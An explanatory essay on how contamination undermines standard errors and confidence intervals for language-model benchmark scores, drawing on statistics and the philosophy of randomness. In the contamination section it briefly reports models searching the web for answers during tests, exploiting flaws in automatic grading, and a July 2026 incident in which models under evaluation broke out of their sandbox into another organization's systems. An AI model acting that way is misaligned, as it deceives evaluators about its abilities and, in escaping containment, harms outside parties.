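# Sampling error in benchmark scores when the developer has seen or can predict the test items

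## Pass rates, standard errors and contamination

A benchmark for a language model is a set of questions or tasks and a rule for marking the answers. Each question or task is an item, and the share of items a model gets right is its pass rate. Benchmarks vary widely in size. MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, has 5,000 items. HumanEval, a collection of short programming tasks, has 164, and one paper of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, has 15. Developers publish pass rates when they release a model, and readers take them as evidence of what the model can do.

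Readers mostly care about a score on 164 programming tasks for what it suggests about other programming tasks. A different 164 would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's pass rate and the pass rate in the population it came from, due to chance in which tasks were sampled.

### The formula

Score each item 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if it doesn't. If a random item from the population has probability $p$ of scoring 1, then a single score has variance $p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent scores divides the variance by $n$, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

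$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The true $p$ is unknown, so analysts use the measured pass rate instead. A model that gets 200 of 400 items right has $p = 0.50$ and $n = 400$, which gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/400} = 0.025$, or 2.5 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so here it runs from 45.1% to 54.9%. The 95% means that if someone repeatedly drew a new set of 400 items and computed an interval from each set, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the population's rate.

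On a 400-item benchmark, the standard error is largest at a pass rate of 50%, where it is 2.5 points, and falls to 1.5 points at 90%. Halving the error at 50% to 1.25 points takes four times as many items, or 1,600.

### Where the randomness comes from

A benchmark's items are fixed once its makers publish it, so it isn't obvious what "the luck of the draw" refers to. Later papers build on the answer in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Miller, who works at the AI company Anthropic, supposes that the items are a random draw from a hypothetical, infinite super-population of unseen items. The aim is to estimate the model's average score over that population, which Miller treats as the model's underlying skill. A more general name for this population is the target population, meaning all the items, existing or possible, on which the pass rate is meant to measure performance.

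Treating a benchmark's items as a random sample is generous. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their items, while 7.0% relied on it alone. Another 12.3% used whatever datasets were easy to get. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most benchmarks therefore did not draw their items at random, and any error in assuming that they did carries over into the standard error.

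Granting the supposition, Miller splits the score on item $i$ into two parts:

$$s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$$

The item part, $x_i$, is the average score the model would get on that item over endlessly many attempts. The answer part, $\epsilon_i$, is how far one particular attempt lands above or below that average. It exists because language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same model can solve a problem on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. The variance of the pass rate splits the same way:

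$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the pass rate and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the answer part on item $i$. Miller works a case in which the $x_i$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The item part then contributes 1/12 and the answer part 1/6, and the two add up to 1/4, which is exactly $p(1-p)$ at $p = 0.50$. Applied to the 400-item example, the choice of items alone would give a standard error of 1.4 points and the randomness of the answers alone 2.0 points. (The variances add, so the standard errors combine as squares, to 2.5.)

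Running the model $K$ times on every item and averaging the scores divides the answer part of the variance by $K$ but doesn't change the item part. In the example, four runs reduce the standard error from 2.5 points to 1.8, and ten runs reduce it to 1.6. More runs can't reduce it below 1.4, because every run uses the same 400 items. An analyst who pooled the ten runs and used $n = 4{,}000$ in the formula would get 0.8 points, half the correct figure. Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, doesn't help either. In a true/false version of the example, Miller shows that removing the randomness this way makes the model always right or always wrong on each item. This triples the item part of the variance, from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the original total variance.

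Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes the same split under the names "data noise" and "prediction noise", and warns that rerunning a model on the same items reveals only prediction noise. Data noise has to be inferred from how much scores vary across items, because the items don't change between runs. Wang says data noise can safely be ignored in one case, when the fixed items are themselves what matters, as with a driving theory test whose full list of questions is public. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, calls accuracy on the fixed items "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the wider population of items "generalized accuracy".

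### Two ways the simple formula comes out too small

The derivation above assumed independent items, but many benchmarks contain clusters of related ones. A reading-comprehension test, for example, may ask a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage will tend to get them all wrong. Twelve questions on one passage therefore provide less information than twelve questions on twelve passages, but the formula counts them equally. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds a term for how strongly scores within a cluster are correlated. Using Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller got a clustered standard error of 1.34 points against a naive one of 0.44, about three times as large. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark, the correction was only 10%.

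Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much scores vary when test items share templates. The study repeatedly drew tests from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that fills templates of grade-school word problems with different names and numbers. When each test had 100 problems from 100 different templates, a small mathematics model's pass rate had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across tests. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, with ten variants of each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval stayed between 13 and 14 points wide, but the share of intervals that contained the true pass rate fell from 99% to 51%.

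A textbook rule from survey sampling explains most of this. With $m$ items per cluster, the variance grows by a factor of about $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ measures how alike the scores within a cluster are. Qiu estimated $\rho$ at 0.74 for these templates. With ten variants per template, the factor is 7.7, so the 100 problems give about as precise an estimate as 13 independent ones.

The interval is also less reliable for small benchmarks. Its 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores follows an approximately normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The approximation can be poor when there are few items. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 independent items with known true pass rates, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. The nominal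 95% interval did so 92.5% of the time at 100 items, and less often with fewer. Part of the reason is that the formula calculates the standard error from the measured pass rate. A model that happens to get all 20 items right has $p = 1$, so its standard error is zero and its interval has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues found intervals like this, and others that extended past 100%, when they applied the formula to real results on a 20-item tool-use benchmark and a 15-item AIME paper.

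Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements for the ordinary interval. The Wilson interval contains every candidate true pass rate that would make the observed score unsurprising, given the standard error that candidate implies. The Bayesian alternative starts by treating every true pass rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $S$ successes in $n$ items, the updated distribution is $\mathrm{Beta}(1+S,\ 1+n-S)$, and the interval is its middle 95%. For 20 right out of 20, both intervals have a lower end of about 84%. For 200 out of 400, the Wilson interval matches the ordinary one to a tenth of a point, so the choice hardly matters at that size. They decline to name a number of items at which the ordinary interval becomes safe, because it depends on the case, and note that the better intervals take no more computation.

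Both of these problems have repairs that work from the scores, given some knowledge of how the items group together. The next one doesn't.

### Contamination

Contamination is any route by which test items, their answers or close copies of them influence the model before or during the test. Some definitions are narrower. *Test of Time* (2025) limits the term to overlap between a benchmark and the model's training data, while *FictionalQA* (2025) also counts "other information about the test set" that leaks into training. The broader definition is more useful here because leaked information can distort a score in the same way whether it reaches the model before or during the test.

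The best-known way for test items to reach a model is through its training data. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the web, and public benchmarks are on the web, often with their answers. Most leading developers don't release their training data, so outsiders can rarely check whether it includes a given benchmark.

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) notes that filtering out exact matches can leave paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussion threads and synthetic data that still point towards the right answer. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) cite a 2023 experiment in which training on rephrased test items, which word-matching filters miss, raised a model of 13 billion parameters to the level of GPT-4, a far stronger model at the time. They define contamination more broadly than most, including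 the documents the item writers worked from and the pattern that a family of items shares. On their account, keeping a test set private stops the items from leaking in any wording, but does nothing about the source documents or shared patterns.

A developer can also contaminate a score without looking at any of the items. Suppose a team runs several versions of a model, or several prompts for the same model, on the benchmark, sees only the pass rates, and keeps whichever scores highest. The top score reflects both real quality and a lucky fit to those particular items, and the luck won't carry over to other items.

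Finally, a model with tools can look for answers during the test itself. NIST reviewed transcripts of models working on coding and computer-security tasks and found some of them searching the internet for walkthroughs and answers, or looking up later versions of the code they had to fix. NIST calls this "solution contamination" and distinguishes it from "grader gaming", where a model exploits a flaw in the automatic marking and doesn't need the answer. Cutting off network access is the main defence against web searches, but it can fail. Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which models under a security evaluation broke out of their sandbox and into another organization's systems. Accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key.

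In Miller's notation, all of these routes can raise $x_i$ more on the test items than across the rest of the target population, so that the pass rate rises more than the skill it is meant to estimate.

The standard error does not account for contamination, because its formula uses only the pass rate $p$ and the number of items $n$. Consider a model that would get half of the target population of items right, but whose developer trained it on enough of a 400-item test to raise its pass rate there to 90%. The formula gives a standard error of 1.5 points and a 95% interval from 87.1% to 92.9%. Before the contamination, the standard error would have been 2.5 points. The contaminated score is 40 points too high, but its interval is narrower than it would have been without contamination.

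Comparing two models on the same items doesn't remove the bias from contamination. Miller recommends item-by-item comparisons because the same items tend to be hard for both models, so the shared difficulty cancels out of the difference in scores. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' item scores, enough to make this cancelling worthwhile. But if only one developer has seen the items, its model's advantage isn't shared and so remains in the difference.

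An example with 40 points of inflation is easy to condemn. Cases are harder to judge when the developer knew only a few of the items, the pool they came from, or the kind of question likely to appear. The derivation of the formula implicitly assumed independence, meaning that the model and its test settings do not depend on which items were drawn, and a published pass rate with its $n$ doesn't show whether that assumption held. The question is when the 2.5 points still describe the error in such cases, and what they describe when they don't.

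## What a pass rate is an estimate of

Whether 2.5 points is the right standard error depends on which pass rate the score is meant to estimate. A reader may care about the model's pass rate on the benchmark's fixed items, on the pool those items came from, or on the wider class of tasks the benchmark stands for.

Suppose the contaminated model's 400 test items came from a pool of 1,000, and the developer trained on those 400 but not the other 600. The model gets 90% of the 400 right, but only 50% of the 600 and 50% of similar tasks elsewhere. Its pass rate on the whole pool is therefore $(0.9 \times 400 + 0.5 \times 600)/1000$, or 66%. The published score of 90% is correct for the fixed items, 24 points too high for the pool and 40 points too high for similar tasks elsewhere. The formula gives a standard error of 1.5 points in all three cases, because it doesn't take into account which pass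 rate is being estimated.

### Fixed items and similar items

In the February 2026 NIST report that separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues evaluated 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in several languages). According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, a simple average with its usual standard error gives confidence intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy.

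Miller's split of the variance shows why. If the target is the fixed items, only the answer part of the variance counts. With $K$ runs on each of $n$ items, the standard error for benchmark accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{fixed}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n^2 K}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i^2}$$

In the 400-item example, the standard error for benchmark accuracy is 2.0 points with one run and 0.6 with ten, while the standard error for generalized accuracy is still 1.6 with ten runs. In the extreme case, where a model always gives the same answer to the same item, one run measures its benchmark accuracy exactly. The standard error is then zero, but the simple formula still gives 2.5 points.

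The choice of target can change whether the difference between two models is significant. NIST points out that some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Suppose two models like the one in the example each take the test ten times and end up 3 points apart, and their average scores on individual items correlate at 0.5. The standard error of the difference is 0.9 points on the fixed items and 1.7 points over the population of similar items. The gap is then 3.3 standard errors on the fixed items but only 1.8 over the population, which is below the usual threshold of 1.96.

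NIST doesn't mention contamination in the summary, but its definitions imply how contamination affects each kind of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy correctly describes a model's performance on the test items, however the model got the answers. If a company's customers ask only a fixed list of 400 questions, a model that has memorized the answers will answer them correctly. The score applies only under the same conditions as the test, so a model that looked up answers online will match its score only where it can look them up again. The score may not reflect generalized accuracy, because memorized answers to 400 questions may not help with a new question.

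NIST also fitted generalized linear mixed models, which estimate how able each model is and how difficult each item is from the full table of scores. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford's AIMS Lab, gives a standard version, which need not match NIST's in every detail. In *Reliability*, the probability $P_{ij}$ that model $i$ gets item $j$ right follows

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \theta_i - \beta_j + \gamma_{ij}$$

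where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $\beta_j$ is the item's difficulty, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is how much better or worse this model does on this item than ability and difficulty predict. The chapter treats each of the three as a draw from a normal distribution.

NIST got narrower intervals for generalized accuracy this way than from averaging repeated runs. The method requires more assumptions about the data, though analysts can check some of them, and NIST claims the gain only for statistical models that are "well specified". The fitted difficulties also showed that GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 language models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for those models.

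The same method separates variation between questions from inconsistency on a single question. Models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks: "Penguins in a Table", which involves word problems about simple tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which involves judging whether arguments are valid. On the penguin task, the models were more consistent on each question, but their scores varied more between questions. Extra runs should therefore help less on that task, at least for generalized accuracy.

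A mixed model cannot be relied on to detect contamination. The effect of memorizing a question belongs in $\gamma_{ij}$, but with one attempt per item, nobody can distinguish memorization from a lucky guess. Repeated attempts fix that problem but leave a worse one. If training on the test raised $\gamma_{ij}$ by the same amount on every item, the scores would be identical to those of a model with a higher $\theta_i$. The gain would then appear as higher ability, with a narrow interval around the estimate.

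### A draw from a finite pool

Because running a model on every item is expensive, an evaluator may test it on a few hundred items drawn from an existing, larger pool. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) cites a cost of $9,337 in fees for running a single model on HELM, a large suite of benchmarks. Kawano and colleagues treat the complete evaluation set as a finite population whose pass rate is a fixed number. All the sampling randomness comes from the evaluator's draw, so the analysis doesn't need a hypothetical super-population like Miller's.

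A draw from a finite pool has a smaller error than the simple formula gives, because the evaluator doesn't put an item back after drawing it. Drawing an easy item leaves slightly fewer easy items for the rest of the test. If the scores in a pool of $N$ items have variance $\sigma^2$, any two drawn scores have covariance $-\sigma^2/(N-1)$. Adding up the variances and covariances for $n$ items gives

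$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2 - n(n-1)\frac{\sigma^2}{N-1}\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}$$

The standard error is therefore the simple one multiplied by $\sqrt{(N-n)/(N-1)}$, the finite-population correction. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), a paper on replacing benchmarks with small subsets, uses the same factor and notes that all errors are zero when the subset is the whole benchmark.

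For 400 items from a pool of 1,000, the correction is $\sqrt{600/999} = 0.775$, which reduces the standard error from 2.5 points to 1.9. This assumes the model gives the same answer to an item every time. If its answers vary between runs, the correction applies only to the item part of the variance, because drawing more of the pool doesn't make the model's answer to each item less variable. The table gives the standard error for a single run of 400 items at a pass rate of 50%. The right-hand column uses the earlier example, where the items contribute 1/12 to the variance and the answers contribute 1/6.

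| Pool size | Same answer every time | Answers vary between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 400 (the whole pool) | 0 points | 2.0 points |
| 500 | 1.1 points | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 10,000 | 2.4 points | 2.5 points |
| Infinite | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |

The correction hardly matters for a pool of 10,000, but many benchmarks draw on far fewer distinct sources. In Qiu's study of GSM-Symbolic, some tests used 40 of the 85 main templates. A rule that omitted the correction was off by 13–21%, entirely because of that omission.

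The finite-population correction is appropriate only when the score is meant to estimate the pass rate on the pool itself. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) separates two sources of randomness: the process that generated the pool, and the draw from the pool. For a model that always gives the same answer to a given item, drawing 400 items from 1,000 contributes a standard error of 1.9 points. The 1,000 items are themselves a sample of all possible items, which contributes another 1.6 points. The square root of the sum of their squares is 2.5 points, the same as the simple formula gives. A test that uses every item in a pool of 400 therefore has no sampling error as an estimate of the pass rate on that pool, but it has a standard error of 2.5 points as an estimate of the pass rate on all possible items.

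The effect of contamination on an estimate of the pool's pass rate depends on which items the developer trained on. In the opening example, training on only the drawn items produced the 24-point error. If the developer had instead trained on all 1,000 items and raised the pass rate evenly to 90%, a random draw of 400 would have estimated the pool's rate correctly, but that rate would no longer have been a guide to performance on other tasks.

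### The wider class of tasks

Most readers want to know whether the model can program or do mathematics, not just how well it does on a pool of items. Reaching that conclusion from a score takes several inferences, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) distinguishes. A generalization inference goes from the score to new items from the same source. An extrapolation inference then extends the conclusion to other benchmarks with the same purpose, and a conceptualization inference extends it from those benchmarks to the task itself, such as classifying images.

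Sampling error arises only in the generalization inference. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are together sufficient for this inference: the test data are independent of the model, they are independent draws from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. Extrapolation requires evidence that performance holds across related benchmarks, and conceptualization requires an argument that the items represent the task.

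*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that adding benchmark questions makes the benchmark score more precise but isn't enough to support a claim about professional work. That claim needs a sample of actual work tasks, selected by a written rule and scored against independently prepared criteria.

Contamination can interrupt this chain at different places, and *ConStat* (2024), a method for detecting contamination, classifies it by how far the inflated performance carries over. In syntax-specific contamination, the model has memorized the exact items and does worse when they are reworded. In sample-specific contamination, the inflated performance doesn't carry over to new items from the same distribution, so the generalization inference fails. In benchmark-specific contamination, it carries over to such items but not to a different benchmark for the same task. For example,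 a model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, might be inflated relative to its score on MathQA, another set of mathematics problems.

*ConStat* rates the benchmark-specific type as by far the least severe. That seems right for judging whether a model has memorized answers. But a developer who trains for a known kind of item can still mislead readers about how well the model does mathematics, even though it would score about the same on new items of that kind.

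### Benchmarks that nobody drew at random

Bean and colleagues found in their review that random sampling was uncommon. They also found that 27.0% of benchmarks relied partly on easily available datasets, and that the makers of 55.2% deliberately picked at least some of their items to cover a range of tasks. If the items weren't drawn at random, it's fair to ask why a standard error that assumes random draws should apply.

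In *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, Berk and Freedman (2001) raise this objection to research in criminology, where researchers often study whatever records they can get. Their example is a survey of women living in a shelter for abused spouses. The researchers could treat the residents as the whole population, in which case there is no sampling error to estimate. They could treat them as a random sample of the residents of all local shelters, but admission depends on the season, whether a woman has children and each shelter's policies. Or they could treat them as a random sample from an imagined population of all the residents that the same social processes might have produced. Berk and Freedman object that this last option is circular, because the population is defined only as one from which the data would be a random sample, and they call inferences to such populations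 "imaginary."

The objection also applies to benchmarks. AIME contestants may not use calculators, so the problem setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Bean and colleagues warn that results on such problems wouldn't predict performance with larger numbers, which are hard for language models. AIME problems are therefore not a random sample of mathematics problems. An analyst can call them a random sample of "problems like those in the AIME", but that claim depends entirely on what "like" means.

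*Alternative Model-Based and Design-Based Frameworks for Inference From Samples to Populations* (Sterba, 2009) describes two long-standing traditions in survey statistics. In Jerzy Neyman's design-based tradition, randomness comes from how the sample is drawn, so the draw must actually be random. Kawano and colleagues work in this tradition. In R. A. Fisher's model-based tradition, randomness comes from a statistical model of how the values arose. Fisher accepted that a non-random sample gives no statistical basis for conclusions about a particular finite population. He instead drew conclusions about the infinite set of values that the model could generate.

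In this argument, the analyst first writes down a model of how the scores arise. The analyst then assumes a distribution for the part that the model leaves unexplained, and this assumption makes the observed values "epistemically random", whether or not anyone sampled at random. Finally, the analyst adjusts for any differences between how the items were selected and simple random sampling, until nothing distinguishes the observed values from any other set that the model could have generated.

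For a benchmark, the statistical model might assume that the 400 items a team wrote from a set of instructions are no different in kind from the next 400 they would write. Someone could test this by asking the same team for another 400 items and comparing the scores, so the assumption is less circular than it may seem. Under this model, the standard error estimates how much the score would vary from batch to batch, which is worth knowing even if the batches don't represent mathematics as a whole.

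The reply depends heavily on the last step, and Sterba's simulations show what happens when researchers skip it. When group membership correlated with the outcome at 0.50, ignoring that a sample came equally from four groups made one standard error 49% too large. Ignoring clusters made it 55% too small. Selecting cases by their outcome biased the estimates themselves. Contamination resembles this last case. The model has already learned from the test items, so they differ from others the writers might have produced, and this difference directly affects the score. An analyst could adjust for it by separating seen items from unseen ones, but only with a record of which items the model had seen.

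The model-based reply therefore justifies the standard error only if the items are like a random sample from this process. Scores alone can't establish that they are. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that no one can directly test the assumption of independent draws from one distribution. Even a careful attempt to repeat the process may fail to reproduce it. They describe a 2019 study that built a new test set for ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, by following the original collection procedure. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, and the study attributed the drop to subtle differences in collection, not to years of tuning on the old images.

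If a benchmark's items don't represent the tasks they stand for, adding more items of the same kind makes the confidence interval less likely to contain the true pass rate. Suppose convenient items are on average 3 points easier than those tasks. With 400 items and a standard error of 2.5 points, the 95% interval contains the true pass rate about 78% of the time. With 1,600 items the figure falls to 33%, and with 10,000 the interval almost never contains the true rate, because it narrows around a value that is 3 points too high.

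Kawano and colleagues demonstrated the same effect on PRISM, a dataset in which people rated every response they received from language models, so the true average was known. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as others, then analysed the samples as if they were random. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time. When they sampled 5% of the data, the correlation between a response's rating and its presence in the sample was only 0.029 in magnitude.

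Assuming a hypothetical super-population creates another problem, which is specific to contamination. When an evaluator draws 400 items from a pool on a known date, one can ask whether the developer had any information about which items would be drawn. When the items are only treated as if they were randomly drawn, no draw took place. The condition that the model does not depend on the draw then becomes a claim that the developer would have built the same model if the same writers had produced different items.

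## Randomness relative to what an observer knows

When an evaluator draws 400 items from a pool, one developer may be able to work out which items were drawn while another knows nothing about them. Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023), in *Pseudointelligence*, illustrate the point with a coin toss. Tessa tosses a coin and Obi calls it to decide who starts a game. If Obi has only his eyesight, the toss is fair. If he has sensors that measure how the coin leaves Tessa's hand, and a computer that can work out the result in a millisecond, he can easily call it correctly. The same toss is random enough for the game only in the first case.

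### Pseudorandomness

Murty and colleagues take a definition from the theory of computation. Let $X$ be the finite set of possible outcomes, $U_X$ the uniform distribution (every outcome equally likely) and $P$ the distribution that actually produces the outcome. A distinguisher $d$ is a test that examines an outcome and accepts or rejects it. The distribution $P$ is $\varepsilon$-pseudorandom against a class $D$ of distinguishers if, for every $d$ in $D$,

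$$\left|\Pr_{x \leftarrow P}[d(x)\text{ accepts}] - \Pr_{x \leftarrow U_X}[d(x)\text{ accepts}]\right| < \varepsilon$$

In other words, no test in the class accepts outcomes from $P$ much more or less often than it accepts truly random ones.

Suppose a program draws 400 items from a pool of 1,000, which allows more than $10^{290}$ possible lists. Such programs usually calculate every draw from a starting number called a seed. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, so the program can produce at most that many lists. Someone with enough computing power can run every seed and accept a list only if some seed produces it. This test accepts every list from the program and almost no truly random list, so the gap between the two acceptance rates is close to 1. Someone who only counts the geometry questions in each list would probably find no gap. The program's draws can therefore be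 pseudorandom against the second person but not the first.

The definition also limits how well Obi can predict the tosses, because a good predictor can be used to tell this coin from a fair one. If Obi could correctly predict each toss from the earlier ones 60% of the time, the test "accept if Obi's prediction comes true" would accept 60% of the time for this coin and 50% for a fair one, a gap of 0.1.

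However, the definition captures only one of Obi's two advantages. The distinguisher sees the outcome $x$ and nothing else, so it can represent his fast computer but not his sensors. Suppose an evaluator picks the 400 items by rolling dice, and the developer gets a copy of the list. The distribution is exactly uniform, so no test of the list alone can find a gap, yet the developer knows every item on it. A natural extension gives the test the observer's information $z$ as well:

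$$\left|\Pr[d(x,z)\text{ accepts}] - \Pr[d(u,z)\text{ accepts}]\right| < \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the real list and $u$ is a new random list, drawn independently of $z$. A developer with a copy of $x$ can test whether a given list matches it, so the gap is again close to 1.

Murty and colleagues adapt the original definition to evaluating language models, with the evaluator as the observer. They define a capability as a distribution over questions and acceptable answers. An evaluator puts questions to a black box containing either the model or the capability itself, then accepts or rejects it. If the evaluator's probability of accepting the model is within $\varepsilon$ of its probability of accepting the capability, it can't distinguish the two. A training method is "pseudointelligent" relative to a class of evaluators and capabilities if, with high probability, it produces models that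 those evaluators can't distinguish from the capabilities.

Murty and colleagues conclude that a claim of intelligence means little unless it specifies the evaluator and the capabilities. They add that evaluators need more resources as developers spend more on models, and that a model's evaluation of itself can't support such a claim.

An ordinary benchmark is a simple evaluator in this framework. It stores some questions and answers, picks a question at random and accepts the black box if its answer matches the stored one. The contaminated model from earlier gets 90% of its 400 test items right but only 50% of similar ones. If every question has one correct answer, this evaluator accepts the capability every time and the model 90% of the time, a difference of 0.1. With fresh items the difference would be 0.5. The definition gives the model and the evaluator different samples of the capability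 to learn from, but a contaminated model has also learned from the evaluator's samples. How many samples each needs remains open, because Murty and colleagues leave provable bounds to future work.

### Betting systems

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness*, people call outcomes random when they occur haphazardly, unpredictably or by chance, three distinct notions. The main accounts of randomness differ partly over which notion is fundamental.

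The mathematician Richard von Mises built his account on long series of results. A theory of probability, he wrote in *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, should aim only to describe "mass phenomena and repetitive events", such as games of chance. His basic object was the *Kollektiv*, an infinite sequence of results. For coin tosses, let 1 stand for heads and 0 for tails. Church, in *On the Concept of a Random Sequence*, published in 1940, restates von Mises's definition as two conditions:

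1. The share of 1s among the first $r$ terms approaches a limit $p$ as $r$ grows.
2. The share of 1s approaches the same $p$ in any infinite subsequence that a rule picks out, provided that the rule decides whether to keep the $n$th term using only $n$ and the terms before it.

The second condition rules out successful betting systems. A gambler who bets on every seventh toss, or only after four tails in a row, gains no advantage in the long run.

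A draw from a benchmark pool fits this picture fairly well. If we go through the 1,000 items in order and write 1 for each item in the test and 0 for each other item, 40% of the terms are 1s. A developer who wants to train on test items without knowing which they are is in the gambler's position. If the developer picks 100 items and the draw is random, about 40 of them will be in the test, typically give or take 5. A developer whose picks regularly included 60 test items would have a working system.

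If "a rule" can be any mathematical function, no sequence with $p$ strictly between 0 and 1 meets von Mises's second condition, so none would count as random. For every such sequence, some function picks out exactly the 1s, whether or not anyone knows that function, and the share of 1s in that selection is 100% instead of $p$.

Church argues that a gambler can use a function to choose bets only if there is a way to calculate its values, so the only rules that matter are those an algorithm could carry out. With this restriction, random sequences exist, and for $p = 1/2$ almost all sequences are random. But no algorithm can generate one, because a gambler could use the same algorithm to calculate each term in advance and bet only on the 1s.

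Church's gambler has unlimited time but must follow an algorithm. Church also suggests a weaker gambler, who can use only primitive recursive functions (roughly, calculations in which the length of every loop is fixed before the loop starts). Some algorithms generate sequences that defeat this gambler. Randomness therefore depends on what the gambler can calculate, much as pseudorandomness depends on the class of distinguishers.

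This account has two limitations when applied to a single benchmark test. First, it gives no probability to an individual event. *Roots of Randomness*, a study of von Mises's theory, uses the example of a woman named Rachel dying at 40. She belongs to the *Kollektiv* of female heavy smokers and to that of sports car drivers, and the probability of dying at 40 is different in each. Likewise, "the probability that item 17 is in this test" has no meaning until someone specifies a series of draws. Second, both conditions concern infinite sequences. Changing the first 1,000 terms does not affect the limits, so no list of 400 items can violate either condition.

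### Random members and reference classes

Henry Kyburg, a philosopher at the University of Rochester, defined randomness relative to a body of knowledge. On his account, an object is a random member of a class with respect to a property if nothing in that knowledge favours using a different class to judge whether the object has the property. The method of selecting the object matters only if that knowledge includes something relevant about the method.

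Kyburg wanted a basis for direct inference, which *The Basic Bayesian Blunder* describes as reasoning from the distribution in a population to the composition of a sample. Inverse inference goes from the sample to the population, as when an evaluator uses a score to estimate a pool's pass rate. A confidence interval lets the evaluator draw an inverse inference from a direct one. About 95% of random samples of 400 items have a pass rate within 1.96 standard errors of the pool's. If the evaluator's sample is a random member of the class of such samples with respect to being that close, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it is that close. An evaluator who knows that the developer trained on the items can't reason this way, because the sample also belongs to the class of samples that developers have trained on, and far fewer of those are close.

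The probability we give an outcome depends on which class we choose, and the difficulty of choosing is known as the reference class problem. Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* gives the example of a neighbour's dog, Flint. If 5% of dogs have fleas, it seems reasonable to give a probability of 0.05 that Flint has them. But Flint is also a dachshund, a small dog and perhaps a brown one, and each class may have a different rate. A test item can also belong to several classes. It may be a geometry question, a question from 2019 and a question whose answer is on a public forum, and a model may have a different pass rate on each.

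The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the classic answer, which is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Thorn describes several difficulties with this rule. Suppose 60% of small breeds and 40% of boarhounds live to twelve. Dachshunds are both, but there are no figures for dachshunds. Neither class is narrower than the other, so Reichenbach would make no judgement, though a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 seems reasonable. The rule also has trouble with artificial classes, such as the one consisting of Flint and all the dachshunds that die before twelve. That class is very narrow, but its statistics are no help in predicting whether Flint will live to twelve. Finally, the narrowest class contains only Flint, and the share of its members that live to twelve must be 0 or 1. If that class always took priority, no useful direct inference would be possible.

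Kyburg's solution was to express what is known about each class as an interval. A narrower class overrides a broader one only if its interval doesn't contain the broader one's. Thorn illustrates this with university graduates. Suppose 25% of Californians have a degree, and the share among southern Californians is known only to be between 10% and 40%. That interval contains 25%, so Kyburg's rule permits using 25% for a southern Californian. If the interval were 30% to 50%, it would override the 25% figure. The class containing only Flint has the interval from 0 to 1, which contains every other interval, so it never overrides a broader class. Thorn accepts the general approach but argues that this rule, like two later alternatives, permits some bad inferences.

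### Levi's objection and Kyburg's reply

Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia, objected that people should not ignore details just because they have no statistics for them. His example in *Kyburg on Random Designators* (1983) is a coin that he tosses in room 728 of Philosophy Hall. Most people would ignore the room and the person and use the coin's general chance of landing heads. Levi argues that this assumes neither affects the outcome, which is a substantive claim about chances, not a rule of method. He thinks the judgement should use the chance for the most specific description known to be true.

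This principle is hard to satisfy with benchmarks. An evaluator may know that the 400 items were drawn at random from a pool and that the developer downloaded the whole pool in March. If the evaluator then uses the ordinary standard error, they are assuming that the download did not affect the score.

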